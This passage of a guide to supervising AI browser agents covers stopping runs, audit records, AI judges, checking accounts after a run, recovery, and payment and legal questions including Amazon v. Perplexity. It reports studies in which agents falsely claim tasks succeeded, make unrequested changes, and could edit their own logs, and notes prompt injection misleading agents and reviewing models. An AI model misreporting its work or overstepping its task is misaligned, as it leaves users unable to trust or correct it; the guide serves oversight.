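Closing the laptop may not end a Spark task, because Google can move it to the remote browser. Users can turn off Spark's browsing on a particular device, but they should also stop the task itself. Similarly, a Cowork session can still use online connectors after the user quits the Claude desktop app.

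If the agent doesn't respond, the user can end its login sessions as a backup. Many sites let users sign out of all devices from their account settings, which the user can do on a phone without going through the agent. Signing out only on the phone leaves the agent's session open. If the agent has a connector to the same service, the user has to disconnect that separately.

In an emergency, the user should stop the agent first, then end its sessions on any site where it could still do damage, and pause the schedule before the next run. Closing the browser first might hide what the agent is doing without stopping it.

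### Ten minutes with an unread alert

Suppose a user asks an agent to remove duplicate events from a family calendar, and the agent mistakes weekly appointments for duplicates. It takes one action every five seconds and needs three actions to delete an event. When it starts, it alerts the user that it is removing duplicates, but the user is in a meeting.

| Time | What happens | Actions so far |
|---|---|---|
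| 14:00:00 | The agent sends the alert and begins deleting | 0 |
| 14:10:00 | The user sees the alert | 120 |
| 14:10:30 | The user has opened the app, found the problem and pressed "stop" | 126 |
| 14:10:40 | The stop reaches the harness, which ends the loop | 128 |

By then the agent has deleted 42 events and is partway through another. The stop button's delay accounts for only two of the 128 actions, so a faster button would hardly help. Nearly all the damage happened before the user looked at the phone. If the user had been asleep for eight hours, the agent could have taken 5,760 actions.

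If the agent had asked for permission to delete a list of events instead of sending an alert, and had waited for the answer, the meeting would have delayed the work by ten minutes and the calendar would be intact.

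## Finding out afterwards what the agent did

The user who stopped the agent after it deleted 42 calendar events now has to find out which 42. When a run ends without an alert, the user doesn't even know whether there is anything to look for. For each action that matters, a reviewer needs six facts:

| Fact | Example from the calendar |
|---|---|
| The action | Deleted "Piano lesson" on Thursday at 16:00 |
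| The time | 14:03:15 |
| The page at that moment | A week with piano lessons on Monday and Thursday |
| The account | The shared family calendar |
| The instruction or approval behind it | "Remove duplicate events", with no separate approval |
| The result | The event is gone, and the calendar has emailed a cancellation to the teacher |

The agent mistook two weekly lessons for duplicates, and the user can see why by looking at the page it was using. The user can learn what to repair from the result, which includes an email to the teacher. A list of the agent's clicks wouldn't include that email, because the calendar service sent it.

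### Where the evidence is

No single source supplies all six facts, and the sources differ in who can change them and how long they last.

| Source | What is missing | Who can alter it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's summary | Most steps, and any mistake the agent didn't detect | The agent writes it, and text on a web page can influence it | Usually as long as the chat |
| The action record | Often the page itself, and whatever the website did in response | For a self-hosted agent, anyone who can edit the files | Until someone deletes it or a retention period ends |
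| Screenshots | Anything off the screen or between two captures | Whoever stores them | Varies by product, and the user may never get them |
| Browser history | Clicks, typed text and results | Anyone who uses that profile | Until the user or the browser clears it |
| The provider's logs | Anything that never reached the provider, and often images | The provider, though users can delete some sessions | From 30 days to several years |
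| The website's logs | The reason for the action, and often whether a person or an agent took it | The site's operator | The site decides, and the user sees only part of them |

Products also differ in how detailed a record of the agent's actions they offer. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found detailed records of actions, with the model's reasoning, in 10 of the 30 agents they studied. Six more had only a summary of the reasoning. Another 12 had no monitoring of use, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit.

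### When the agent wrongly reports success

The agent's summary is the quickest source to read and the least dependable. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which agents changed flights, processed returns or fixed phone problems. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. In 616 of those failures (36%, or about one in 16 of all the conversations), the agent told the customer that it had completed an action when the system's data showed otherwise.

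False reports made up 45% of the failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in phone support tasks, where the simulated customer could independently check the state of the phone. Such checks may discourage false reports, but only one group of tasks allowed them, so Advani can't rule out other explanations.

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested browser agents on 519 tasks. Each agent did every task twice, once on a normal site and once on a site with an added complication, such as a server error, a decoy message or a false "Saved" notice. The researchers scored each run by the data stored on the site, not by the agent's report. On the altered sites, 54% to 85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed, depending on the agent.

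In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return on an imitation of Amazon, and the site falsely confirmed it. At the fifth step, the agent declared the task finished without checking the order's status. Agents failed 70% of the tasks that included this kind of false confirmation.

These rates come from sites designed to cause trouble, and newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the rate in everyday use is probably much lower. The complications were fair, though, since people succeeded 66% of the time at their first attempt on a subset of the altered tasks. The best agent's success rate was 44.5% across all of them.

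In 75% of the failures that Yin and colleagues classified for the six main agents, the agent stopped with a required change missing. In another 18%, it made every required change but usually also altered something else. A user who checks only for the requested changes would accept the runs in this second group as successes.

Agents often check their work, but not closely enough. According to *DevicesWorld* (2026), they frequently confirm that a file exists or that a command ran without an error, but don't check whether the contents are right. An agent collecting invoices could similarly report saving 20 invoices when two of the files are copies of a login page.

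False reports are also common in programming, where more records are available. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 work reports (37%). Of another 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them, 69% overstated success. In one case, an agent reported that its change would create missing database tables. The agent had made the change, but the change discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, and the user found out only when the same errors came back.

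### What companies can retrieve from Claude Cowork

Anthropic's records for Claude Cowork changed considerably during 2026. According to the March version of Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which lets a company's reviewers retrieve records of how its staff use Claude. Cowork kept its conversation history on each user's computer, where administrators couldn't export it. Anthropic advised companies that needed an audit trail not to use Cowork for regulated work.

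Anthropic has since closed part of this gap. Its *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a beta version of this coverage for Enterprise customers, and Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026) dates the general release to 26 August. The audit log still leaves Cowork out. Anthropic's list of logged events includes sign-ins, invitations and renamed conversations, but no Cowork actions. Anthropic's current guidance for companies no longer mentions data exports for Cowork, so it is unclear whether exports now include Cowork.

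The records a reviewer can get depend on the plan and how the session started. The event stream in this table is a live feed of Cowork's activity that a company can send to its own monitoring software.

| Session | Who can read the conversation | Event stream |
|---|---|---|
| Cowork on an individual plan | The user | Not available |
| Cowork on a Team plan | The member | Optional, with the same limits as for Enterprise |
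| Enterprise: started in the desktop app, on the computer or in the cloud | The member and the company's reviewers | Optional, and can include content |
| Enterprise: started on the web or a phone | The member and the company's reviewers | Optional, metadata only |
| Enterprise: scheduled task in the cloud | The member and the company's reviewers | Optional, metadata only |
| Enterprise: the Chrome extension's own chat | The member and the company's reviewers | None documented |

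Transcripts give reviewers the most detail. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, a transcript includes the user's messages, Claude's replies, and the tool calls with their text results, but omits Claude's reasoning and all images. If the agent worked from screenshots, a reviewer may therefore see its clicks but not the pages it was viewing. The transcript cuts off long tool inputs and results at 10,000 bytes unless the reviewer requests more, up to about a megabyte.

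Some details could mislead a reviewer. Tool results and instruction files are also labeled "user", so the person may not have typed the text under that label. The session has an ID for the Claude user but no field for the website account the agent used, so the reviewer has to work out the account from the page text. Each cloud run of a scheduled task is a separate session that belongs to an agent instead of a person and doesn't include the task's name.

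The transcript marks where compaction took place, so a reviewer can look for the point where an instruction such as "Don't pay anything" may have disappeared. But if the organization has a finite retention period, the transcript may not show some of the text after the marker, possibly including the summary.

For sessions on the user's computer, Anthropic assembles the transcript from the requests that reach its servers, so the transcript shows what Claude received and returned, not what happened on the computer. Anthropic keeps these transcripts for six years by default, but captures them only while the company using Claude has the Compliance API turned on. A company that turns it on after an incident can't retrieve earlier local sessions. Anthropic sets no default time limit on keeping cloud sessions, but the company can't recover a deleted session through the API.

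Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains that the event stream reports whether the user approved each tool call, rejected it, or had already given permission. The stream can also include the result of the automatic safety check. Nothing is sent until an administrator sets up a destination. By default, the events contain only metadata, so a reviewer might learn that Claude used a browser tool at 03:12 under an existing permission, but not which address it opened.

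Companies can add those details for sessions that start in the desktop app, but not for scheduled cloud tasks or sessions that start on the web or a phone. The stream therefore has the least detail about the runs people are least likely to watch. Event numbering also restarts when a session resumes, so Anthropic advises sorting events by time first.

Dispatch shows the user the outcome rather than every step, but the user can open the underlying session. The event stream covers the Cowork tasks that Dispatch starts on a computer, but not its coding sessions. Anthropic documents Dispatch only for the Pro and Max plans, which have no event stream, but Harmonic Security found Dispatch on a Team plan on 10 September. Some companies may therefore have Dispatch sessions they didn't expect.

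People on individual plans have to rely on what the app shows them. Anthropic recommends checking the results of scheduled tasks after each run and lists past runs on a "Scheduled" page. When a cloud session ends, Anthropic removes its temporary environment, so the user can't examine it afterwards.

### OpenClaw's records on the user's computer

OpenClaw users keep most of the records themselves. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed an early 2026 version of OpenClaw on a test computer. They performed one action at a time and compared the disk before and after each to see which files had changed.

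OpenClaw's most detailed record of what the agent did was the session transcript, which contained the conversation, the tool calls and the model's reasoning. OpenClaw also saved the definitions of scheduled tasks and a log of each scheduled run. Old copies of its settings file can show which permissions applied at the time. Other logs went to a temporary folder, so a user who suspects a problem should copy them before restarting the computer. Later versions may store some of these records elsewhere.

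This record includes the reasoning that Anthropic withholds, but it is easier to tamper with. An agent that can run commands under the user's account may be able to edit or delete its transcript, and so may malware. If the user copies the files to another device after each run, the agent can't reach the copy. Like Anthropic's transcripts, the copy may contain secrets.

Even a complete record leaves some questions open. Gruber and Hilgert stress that it is hard to separate what the agent did from what the user asked for, knew about or intended. Repeating the run may not help, because the same request can lead the model to act differently and leave different traces.

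### Why a website may not know who acted

A website's log is good evidence of what changed, because neither the agent nor the user can normally edit it, but it is weaker evidence of who made the change. Sites typically log the account, the network address and some browser details, and an agent in the user's own browser shares all of these with the user. Anthropic notes that traffic from Cowork's browsers looks like traffic from the user's device, even when the user is controlling Cowork from a phone.

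A site can try to recognize an agent by its browser fingerprint, a combination of technical details such as screen size and fonts. *FP-Agent* (2026) compares the fingerprints of several agents. The Atlas agent, Claude and the open-source agent Browser Use had the same fingerprint. On a Mac, these three and Comet also reported attributes of the user's own computer, such as its screen resolution and number of processor cores. ChatGPT's agent, which ran on OpenAI's servers, always had the same unusual screen size. A site could therefore recognize some agents, but an update could change the details the site relies on.

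An agent's actions would be easier to trace if agents identified themselves. Staufer and colleagues found that 7 of the 30 agents published a stable browser label and a range of network addresses that sites could check. Six others used labels like Chrome's with home or local addresses. A label alone is weak evidence because any program can copy it.

Cryptographic signatures are harder to fake. The provider publishes a public key and keeps the matching private key secret. The agent signs its requests with the private key, and the site uses the public key to check the signature. At the end of 2025, ChatGPT's agent was the only one in the index that signed its requests.

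If agents sign their requests, a supplier's log could show that ChatGPT's agent changed a billing address, but not whether the user asked for the change. An unsigned request could come from a person or from one of the many agents that don't sign. Signing is easier when the browser runs on the provider's servers, because an agent on the user's computer might need a key there, and malware could steal it.

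Providers also have a reason not to identify their agents, because sites can block agents that identify themselves. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its Comet browser didn't identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching content for a user works "just like a human assistant" and should be free to ignore the rules sites set for automated crawlers.

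Users can make it easier to tell the agent's actions from their own. Some business sites allow several logins for one account, and giving the agent its own login puts its actions under a separate name. Otherwise, the user can stay out of the account during the run. Any change during that time must have come from the agent, another device, someone else with access or the site itself, and the agent's record may show which.

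### Asking another model to review the run

A user could give the whole record to another AI model and ask whether the run succeeded. These automated judges have had mixed results. Advani tested five models on the customer-service conversations, and none was much better than chance at telling false successes from real ones. When the best judge flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations for human review, it caught 13% of the false successes, compared with about 10% for random selection.

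The judges tended to believe a confident closing message, and giving them the full task specification didn't help. A much simpler program that looked for wording patterns caught 72% of the false successes when it flagged the same share of conversations as the judges did, but half of its warnings were false alarms. It also needs labeled examples from similar tasks, which a company may have but a household won't.

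The judges in that test are now old, and they read only text. Judges of browser runs can also use screenshots, but it matters how they use them. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, report that two earlier judges accepted at least 45% and 22% of the runs that people had marked as failures. Their own system reduced this to between 1% and 8%. It works roughly like this:

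1. A model writes a list of success criteria from the task alone, before it receives the record.
2. It scores every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion.
3. It examines the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and trusts them over the agent's statements.
4. It goes through the run again to look for side effects that the user didn't ask for, such as an extra item in a shopping cart.
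5. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

If 20 of 100 runs fail, a judge that accepts 45% of failures passes nine of them, while one that accepts 5% passes one. However, Rosset and colleagues used human verdicts to guide their system's design, so it may do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

Long runs are hard for an AI judge to process. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) had to send up to hundreds of screenshots in a single request of about 500 megabytes, and succeeded only with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Two judges may also disagree, so a second AI opinion doesn't settle every case. When Qian had models from OpenAI and Anthropic review 150 recorded failures, they differed on 74, although they had to distinguish agents' mistakes from faulty tests, which is harder than deciding whether an errand succeeded.

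| Reviewer | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI judge in Advani | Text of the conversation | Caught 13% of false successes when marking 10% of conversations |
| Simple detector in Advani | Text of the conversation | Caught 72% at the same rate, and half of its warnings were wrong |
| Earlier judges in Rosset and colleagues | Screenshots, in one case with the actions | Accepted at least 45% and 22% of failed runs |
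| New judge in Rosset and colleagues | Relevant screenshots for each criterion, and all actions | Accepted 1% to 8% of failed runs |

A model may judge an agent's report more accurately when asked to check it claim by claim. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a coding agent's report with the record of the agent's work. It scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing faithful and unfaithful reports, compared with about 80% when the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims in the report. For a browser run, the user could ask a second model to find the step that supports each claim in the summary and to list every change that the task didn't call for.

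A second model's answer about what the agent did is useful for deciding which parts of the record to check first, but it shouldn't replace reading the record. The record contains text from the pages the agent visited, so a prompt injection that misled the agent might also mislead the second model. The second model also can't find anything the record omits.

### The cost of reading 1,200 actions

Suppose the agent that collected invoices from 20 suppliers took 1,200 actions overnight, and in one of them it "corrected" the billing address in a supplier's account. At five seconds per action, the user would need 100 minutes to read them all.

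A random sample of 60 actions takes five minutes to read, but it has a 5% chance (60 / 1,200) of including the changed address. For a 95% chance, the user would have to read 1,140 actions, which takes 95 minutes. Sampling works better for repeated mistakes. If the agent changed the address at ten suppliers, the same sample of 60 would have about a 40% chance of including at least one change.

A reviewer may read the relevant log entry and still miss the problem. "Clicked Save" looks harmless, and someone who has already read 800 similar lines may not check what the agent saved.

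### Starting with the accounts

Most of the 1,200 actions only open, scroll or read pages. The user can find important changes faster by looking at the accounts themselves and then at the few actions that could have changed something. For the invoice run, the time might be:

| Check | Time |
|---|---|
| Compare the downloaded files with the list of suppliers, and open each file | 5 minutes |
| Look at the billing details and recent activity in 20 accounts, at 45 seconds each | 15 minutes |
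| Read 30 consequential actions, at 10 seconds each | 5 minutes |

This takes 25 minutes and gives the user two chances to find the changed address, one in the supplier's account and one among the agent's actions.

Some experimental evidence supports checking the state first. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two automated methods against human judgments of 120 completed computer tasks. A program that read the exact state of the application agreed with the people on 113 tasks, while an AI judge agreed on 95. A user who opens the account is doing the same check as the program, but more slowly.

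Yin and colleagues scored each task with two lists, one of the changes the agent had to make and one of the things it had to leave alone. Users can do the same:

1. Before the run, save the current state of anything important, such as addresses, subscriptions, upcoming orders and the number of calendar events.
2. Afterwards, open each account in a different browser and go to the site directly, without using links in the agent's summary. Reload the page, because an old confirmation may still be on the screen.
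3. Check that every requested change is there, including its contents. For an invoice, that means the supplier, the month and the total.
4. Look for changes that nobody requested. Useful places are sent mail, the trash, recent orders, saved addresses, sharing settings, email forwarding rules and connected apps.
5. Search the action record for steps that sent, submitted, saved, deleted, uploaded, shared or paid for something. Match each one with an instruction or approval.
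6. Read the record around errors, blocked actions, compaction and visits to unexpected sites. If there is time left, take a random sample of the rest.
7. If anything looks wrong, save the record and take screenshots of the accounts before deleting the session or correcting the problem.

The order of the checks can change with the task. After a hotel comparison in a signed-out browser, there is no account to check, so the user should compare the prices in the spreadsheet with those on the hotels' pages. After a run in an email account, the user should check the forwarding rules and sent messages first, because a bad rule keeps forwarding mail while the user reads the record.

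This method depends on the user knowing where to look. The agent may have used an account that the user forgot was open, so it helps to check the browser history for unfamiliar sites. Labels in the record can also hide an important action, since a button marked "Continue" may place an order. If the agent changed a setting and later changed it back, the account will look normal even though the setting was wrong for several hours.

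Leaks are the hardest to find because reading or copying data usually leaves the account unchanged. If the agent copied a customer number from one supplier's site into a form on another, both accounts could look the same as before. The record may contain the typed text, unless the provider omitted or shortened it. The user should therefore check every place where the agent typed or uploaded something, even if the site shows no change.

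## Undoing the damage and settling who is responsible

If a user finds a changed billing address or an unwanted order and corrects it right away, an agent that is still running could undo the correction, and someone who has stolen a login could do more harm in the meantime.

### The order of work after a bad run

1. Stop the run with the product's stop button, and pause its schedule.
2. End the login sessions the agent used, starting with email and any account that holds money. Use each site's option to sign out of all devices, and disconnect connectors to the same services.
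3. Change every password, key or token that may have leaked, using a device the agent couldn't control. Start with the email password, because the inbox can reset the others. Then sign out of all devices again, in case someone used an old password in the meantime.
4. Save the chat, the action record, the confirmation emails and screenshots of the affected accounts.
5. Repair the damage, starting with whatever has the nearest deadline.

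If the agent only made a mistake within one account and no secrets leaked, the user can skip the third step. A short deadline can also change the sequence of steps. If a shop is about to ship an unwanted item, the user should take one screenshot and cancel the purchase immediately.

Users should make the repairs themselves or give them to an agent in a new conversation, so that the cause of the damage doesn't carry over.

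### Why a new password may not end a session

Many sites keep a list of open login sessions, and changing the password ends those sessions only if the site's developers programmed it to. Some sites sign out every other device automatically, some offer this as an option, and others leave the sessions open.

Other sites give the browser a signed token that contains the user's identity and an expiry time. These sites check only the signature and the time, so the token works until it expires, unless they also keep a list of canceled tokens.

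If an agent uploads a user's session cookie for a shop to an attacker, changing the password may not lock the attacker out. If the shop's sessions last 30 days and survive a password change, the attacker can stay signed in until the session expires. Clearing the cookies in the agent's browser deletes only that browser's copy. To test whether sessions survive, the user can change the password on another device and then reload the account page in the agent's browser. If the page still opens, the user has to end the session separately.

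### What the user can restore

| Consequence | Can the user reverse it? | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| A draft | Yes, by deleting it | Usually nothing |
| A deleted message | Yes, during the recovery period, which is 30 days for Gmail's trash | After that, only a backup or someone else's copy |
| A purchase | Often, if the shop cancels it or takes it back | Postage, fees, and goods the shop won't accept |
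| A sent message | Rarely; Gmail allows at most 30 seconds | The recipient may have read, copied or acted on it |
| Disclosed data | No | Copies the user can't find or delete |

Recovery periods start when the agent acts, so they can end before the user notices a mistake. Someone who checks a scheduled task every six weeks could find that messages the agent deleted in the first run have already been purged from the trash. A user who is asleep when the agent sends an email can't use a 30-second window to recall it.

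Restoring the original item may also leave other effects in place. The user can put the piano lesson back in the calendar, but also has to write to the teacher, who has already received a cancellation and may have given the time to another student.

Once an agent has disclosed data, the user can only limit the harm. Changing a password or cancelling a card makes the old details useless. A home address or medical diagnosis can't be replaced, and although the user can ask the recipient to delete it, they usually can't confirm that this happened. If the data belongs to an employer or its customers, the user should tell the employer at once. Under the EU's data protection law, an organization generally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to report it to the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

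### Responsibility under the providers' terms

Anthropic tells Cowork users that they "remain responsible for all actions" Claude performs on their behalf. These include purchases, sent messages, changes to data, scheduled tasks and anything Claude does by controlling the screen. Users are also responsible for following other websites' terms, including restrictions on automated access.

It is unclear whether the phrase "on your behalf" covers an action that an attacker caused against the user's wishes. The guidance makes no exception for such actions, so users shouldn't expect Anthropic to cover the loss. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for users outside Europe capped its liability at $100 or the past year's fees for the service, whichever was greater, so even a user with a valid claim might recover little.

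There is a reasonable case for making providers pay more, because they can improve the model and the harness, while users can't inspect either. The usual counterargument is that users choose the task, the accounts and the approval mode, and so control how much damage a mistake can do. Both arguments have some force, but providers' terms put nearly all of the risk on users.

These terms cover only the relationship between the user and the provider. They don't remove a bank's legal duty to refund a payment or a shop's duty to accept a return, and consumer law in some countries may override parts of them.

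### When an agent pays without an instruction to pay

Suppose a user gives an agent access to an account to download invoices, and the agent pays one. The user authorized the agent to use the account but never told it to pay. Payment law mostly predates AI agents, so how courts would treat this is untested.

In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumer accounts. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. But if the consumer gave someone the card, code or other means of access and that person goes beyond what the consumer allowed, the consumer bears the full loss until they tell the bank that the person no longer has permission. The official commentary gives family members and co-workers as examples.

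A bank could use this rule in two ways. It could argue that the agent is the consumer's tool, so the consumer initiated the payment. Or it could compare the agent to a relative who borrowed the card and spent too much. The consumer loses either way. The consumer has a better case if the agent found a login that nobody had given it, since the exception applies only when the consumer provided the access, but the bank could still argue that the agent is a tool.

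Prompt injection makes the question harder. The user could argue that the attacker initiated the transfer, and Regulation E protects people whose card or login a thief obtained by fraud. But an attacker who manipulates the agent may never obtain the login, so the bank could compare the case to a scam in which the victim sends the money personally, which Regulation E generally doesn't cover.

Reporting the payment quickly is still worthwhile. A consumer whose card or login is stolen generally loses at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and at most $500 if they take longer. The loss can exceed $500 if they don't report unauthorized transfers within 60 days of the statement that shows them. For credit cards, a different rule, Regulation Z, limits losses from unauthorized use to $50.

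Under the European Union's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. If the payer denies consenting, the bank has to show that it authenticated the payment correctly, and a record that someone used the card or login isn't necessarily enough. The bank generally has to refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. But a payer who was grossly negligent, for example by being seriously careless with a password, may have to bear the whole loss.

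For the unwanted invoice payment, an EU user could therefore argue that they consented only to downloads. The bank might reply that the user consented in the agreed form when the agent used their login, or that giving an agent the login was grossly negligent. Both replies are untested too. EU banks must also request stronger authentication for many online payments, often through a phone prompt that shows the amount and the recipient. A user who approves that prompt will find it hard to deny consent.

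### Amazon's case against Perplexity

A user's permission also doesn't settle whether a website has to accept the agent. Amazon and Perplexity have been fighting over this since 2025. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), written on Amazon's behalf, accused Perplexity of refusing to be open about its agent's activity in the store. Amazon sued four days later, on 4 November.

Amazon sued under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. It alleges that Perplexity's Comet browser identified itself to the store as Google Chrome, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. To win under the federal law, Amazon must prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorization, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

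In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban* reports. She temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet agent from Amazon's store. The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The court threw out the order on 4 August.

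The appeals court's decision depended on how Comet works. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the browser on the user's computer requests pages from Amazon. The agent sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to go next but never contact Amazon directly. The judges concluded that the agent is a tool and that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. The California claim failed for the same reason.

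Amazon's strongest argument is about control of its own store. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps and argued that they should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). In court, Amazon also argued that an agent does much more than a traditional browser, which only displays pages. Perplexity compared its agent to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. It also maintains that customers' login details stay on their devices and that easier shopping benefits everyone, according to *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (Insurance Journal, 2025).

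The judges didn't choose between these comparisons. According to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, they were also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminally liable for using an agent. Perplexity's account of its servers answers the hacking claim well, but it doesn't explain why a shop should have to serve customers who break its rules.

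The court limited its decision to the meaning of "access" and to the facts about Comet. A cloud browser may be different, because the provider's own servers request the pages. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, suggests in comments on McCarthy's article that a company that does more for its users could at some undefined point become legally responsible for the access.

The decision also leaves users at legal risk. A footnote preserves Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service, and Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. There are no reports of it doing so.

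On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place after Amazon asked it to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case is now back in the district court. Constantin reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. This is the latest reported step, and the courts have not yet decided whether Perplexity is liable on those grounds.

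Amazon can also block agents without waiting for a judgment. That same weekend, it began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. People who had sent Muse to shop got a message that an unauthorized agent violates the store's conditions of use. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Meta says Muse cannot see users' passwords. An overnight order may fail or the shop may restrict the user's account, so users should check a shop's terms before sending an agent there.

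### The wrong filter, ordered twice

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy one water filter for a coffee machine. At 2:10 a.m. it orders a 45-euro filter for a different model. The confirmation page hangs, and at 2:14 the agent orders the same filter again. The user finds both confirmation emails at 7:00.

| Party | What it can do | Evidence it would want |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Cancel the orders or return the filters | The original request, both confirmations and the action record |
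| The shop | Cancel before dispatch, accept a return, or refuse one where the law and its policy allow | Order numbers, times and the condition of the filters |
| The bank | Investigate a disputed payment, then refund it or refuse | The statement, the shop's reply, and how the agent got access to the card |
| The agent's provider | Investigate the fault and perhaps offer a credit, but not cancel the orders | The session, the time and the steps around the second order |

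The user should contact the shop first, because it can solve the problem without deciding who was at fault. If the shop hasn't dispatched the orders, it can probably cancel both. The two orders were for the same item and only four minutes apart, which supports the user's explanation that the second was a mistake.

Suppose the shop cancels one order but has already sent the other. A consumer in the EU can generally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The user has to tell the shop clearly that they are withdrawing, and refusing the parcel isn't enough. The shop then refunds the 45 euros and the standard delivery charge, but the user may have to pay for the return. If the return costs 6 euros, the user loses only that amount. The right has exceptions, including hotel bookings for specific dates, so the same mistake with a room in Lisbon could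 cost the full price.

US law gives no general right to cancel an online purchase, so an American user would depend on the shop's return policy. Arguing that nobody agreed to the second order probably won't help. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, automated systems can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did.

The bank is unlikely to help if the shop delivered what the agent ordered. It could correct a double charge for a single order as a billing error, but here each payment matches a real order. The payments are also hard to call unauthorized, because the user gave the agent the card to buy a filter. If the user still disputes the payments, they should tell the bank that an agent placed the orders, because reporting the payments as theft would be false.
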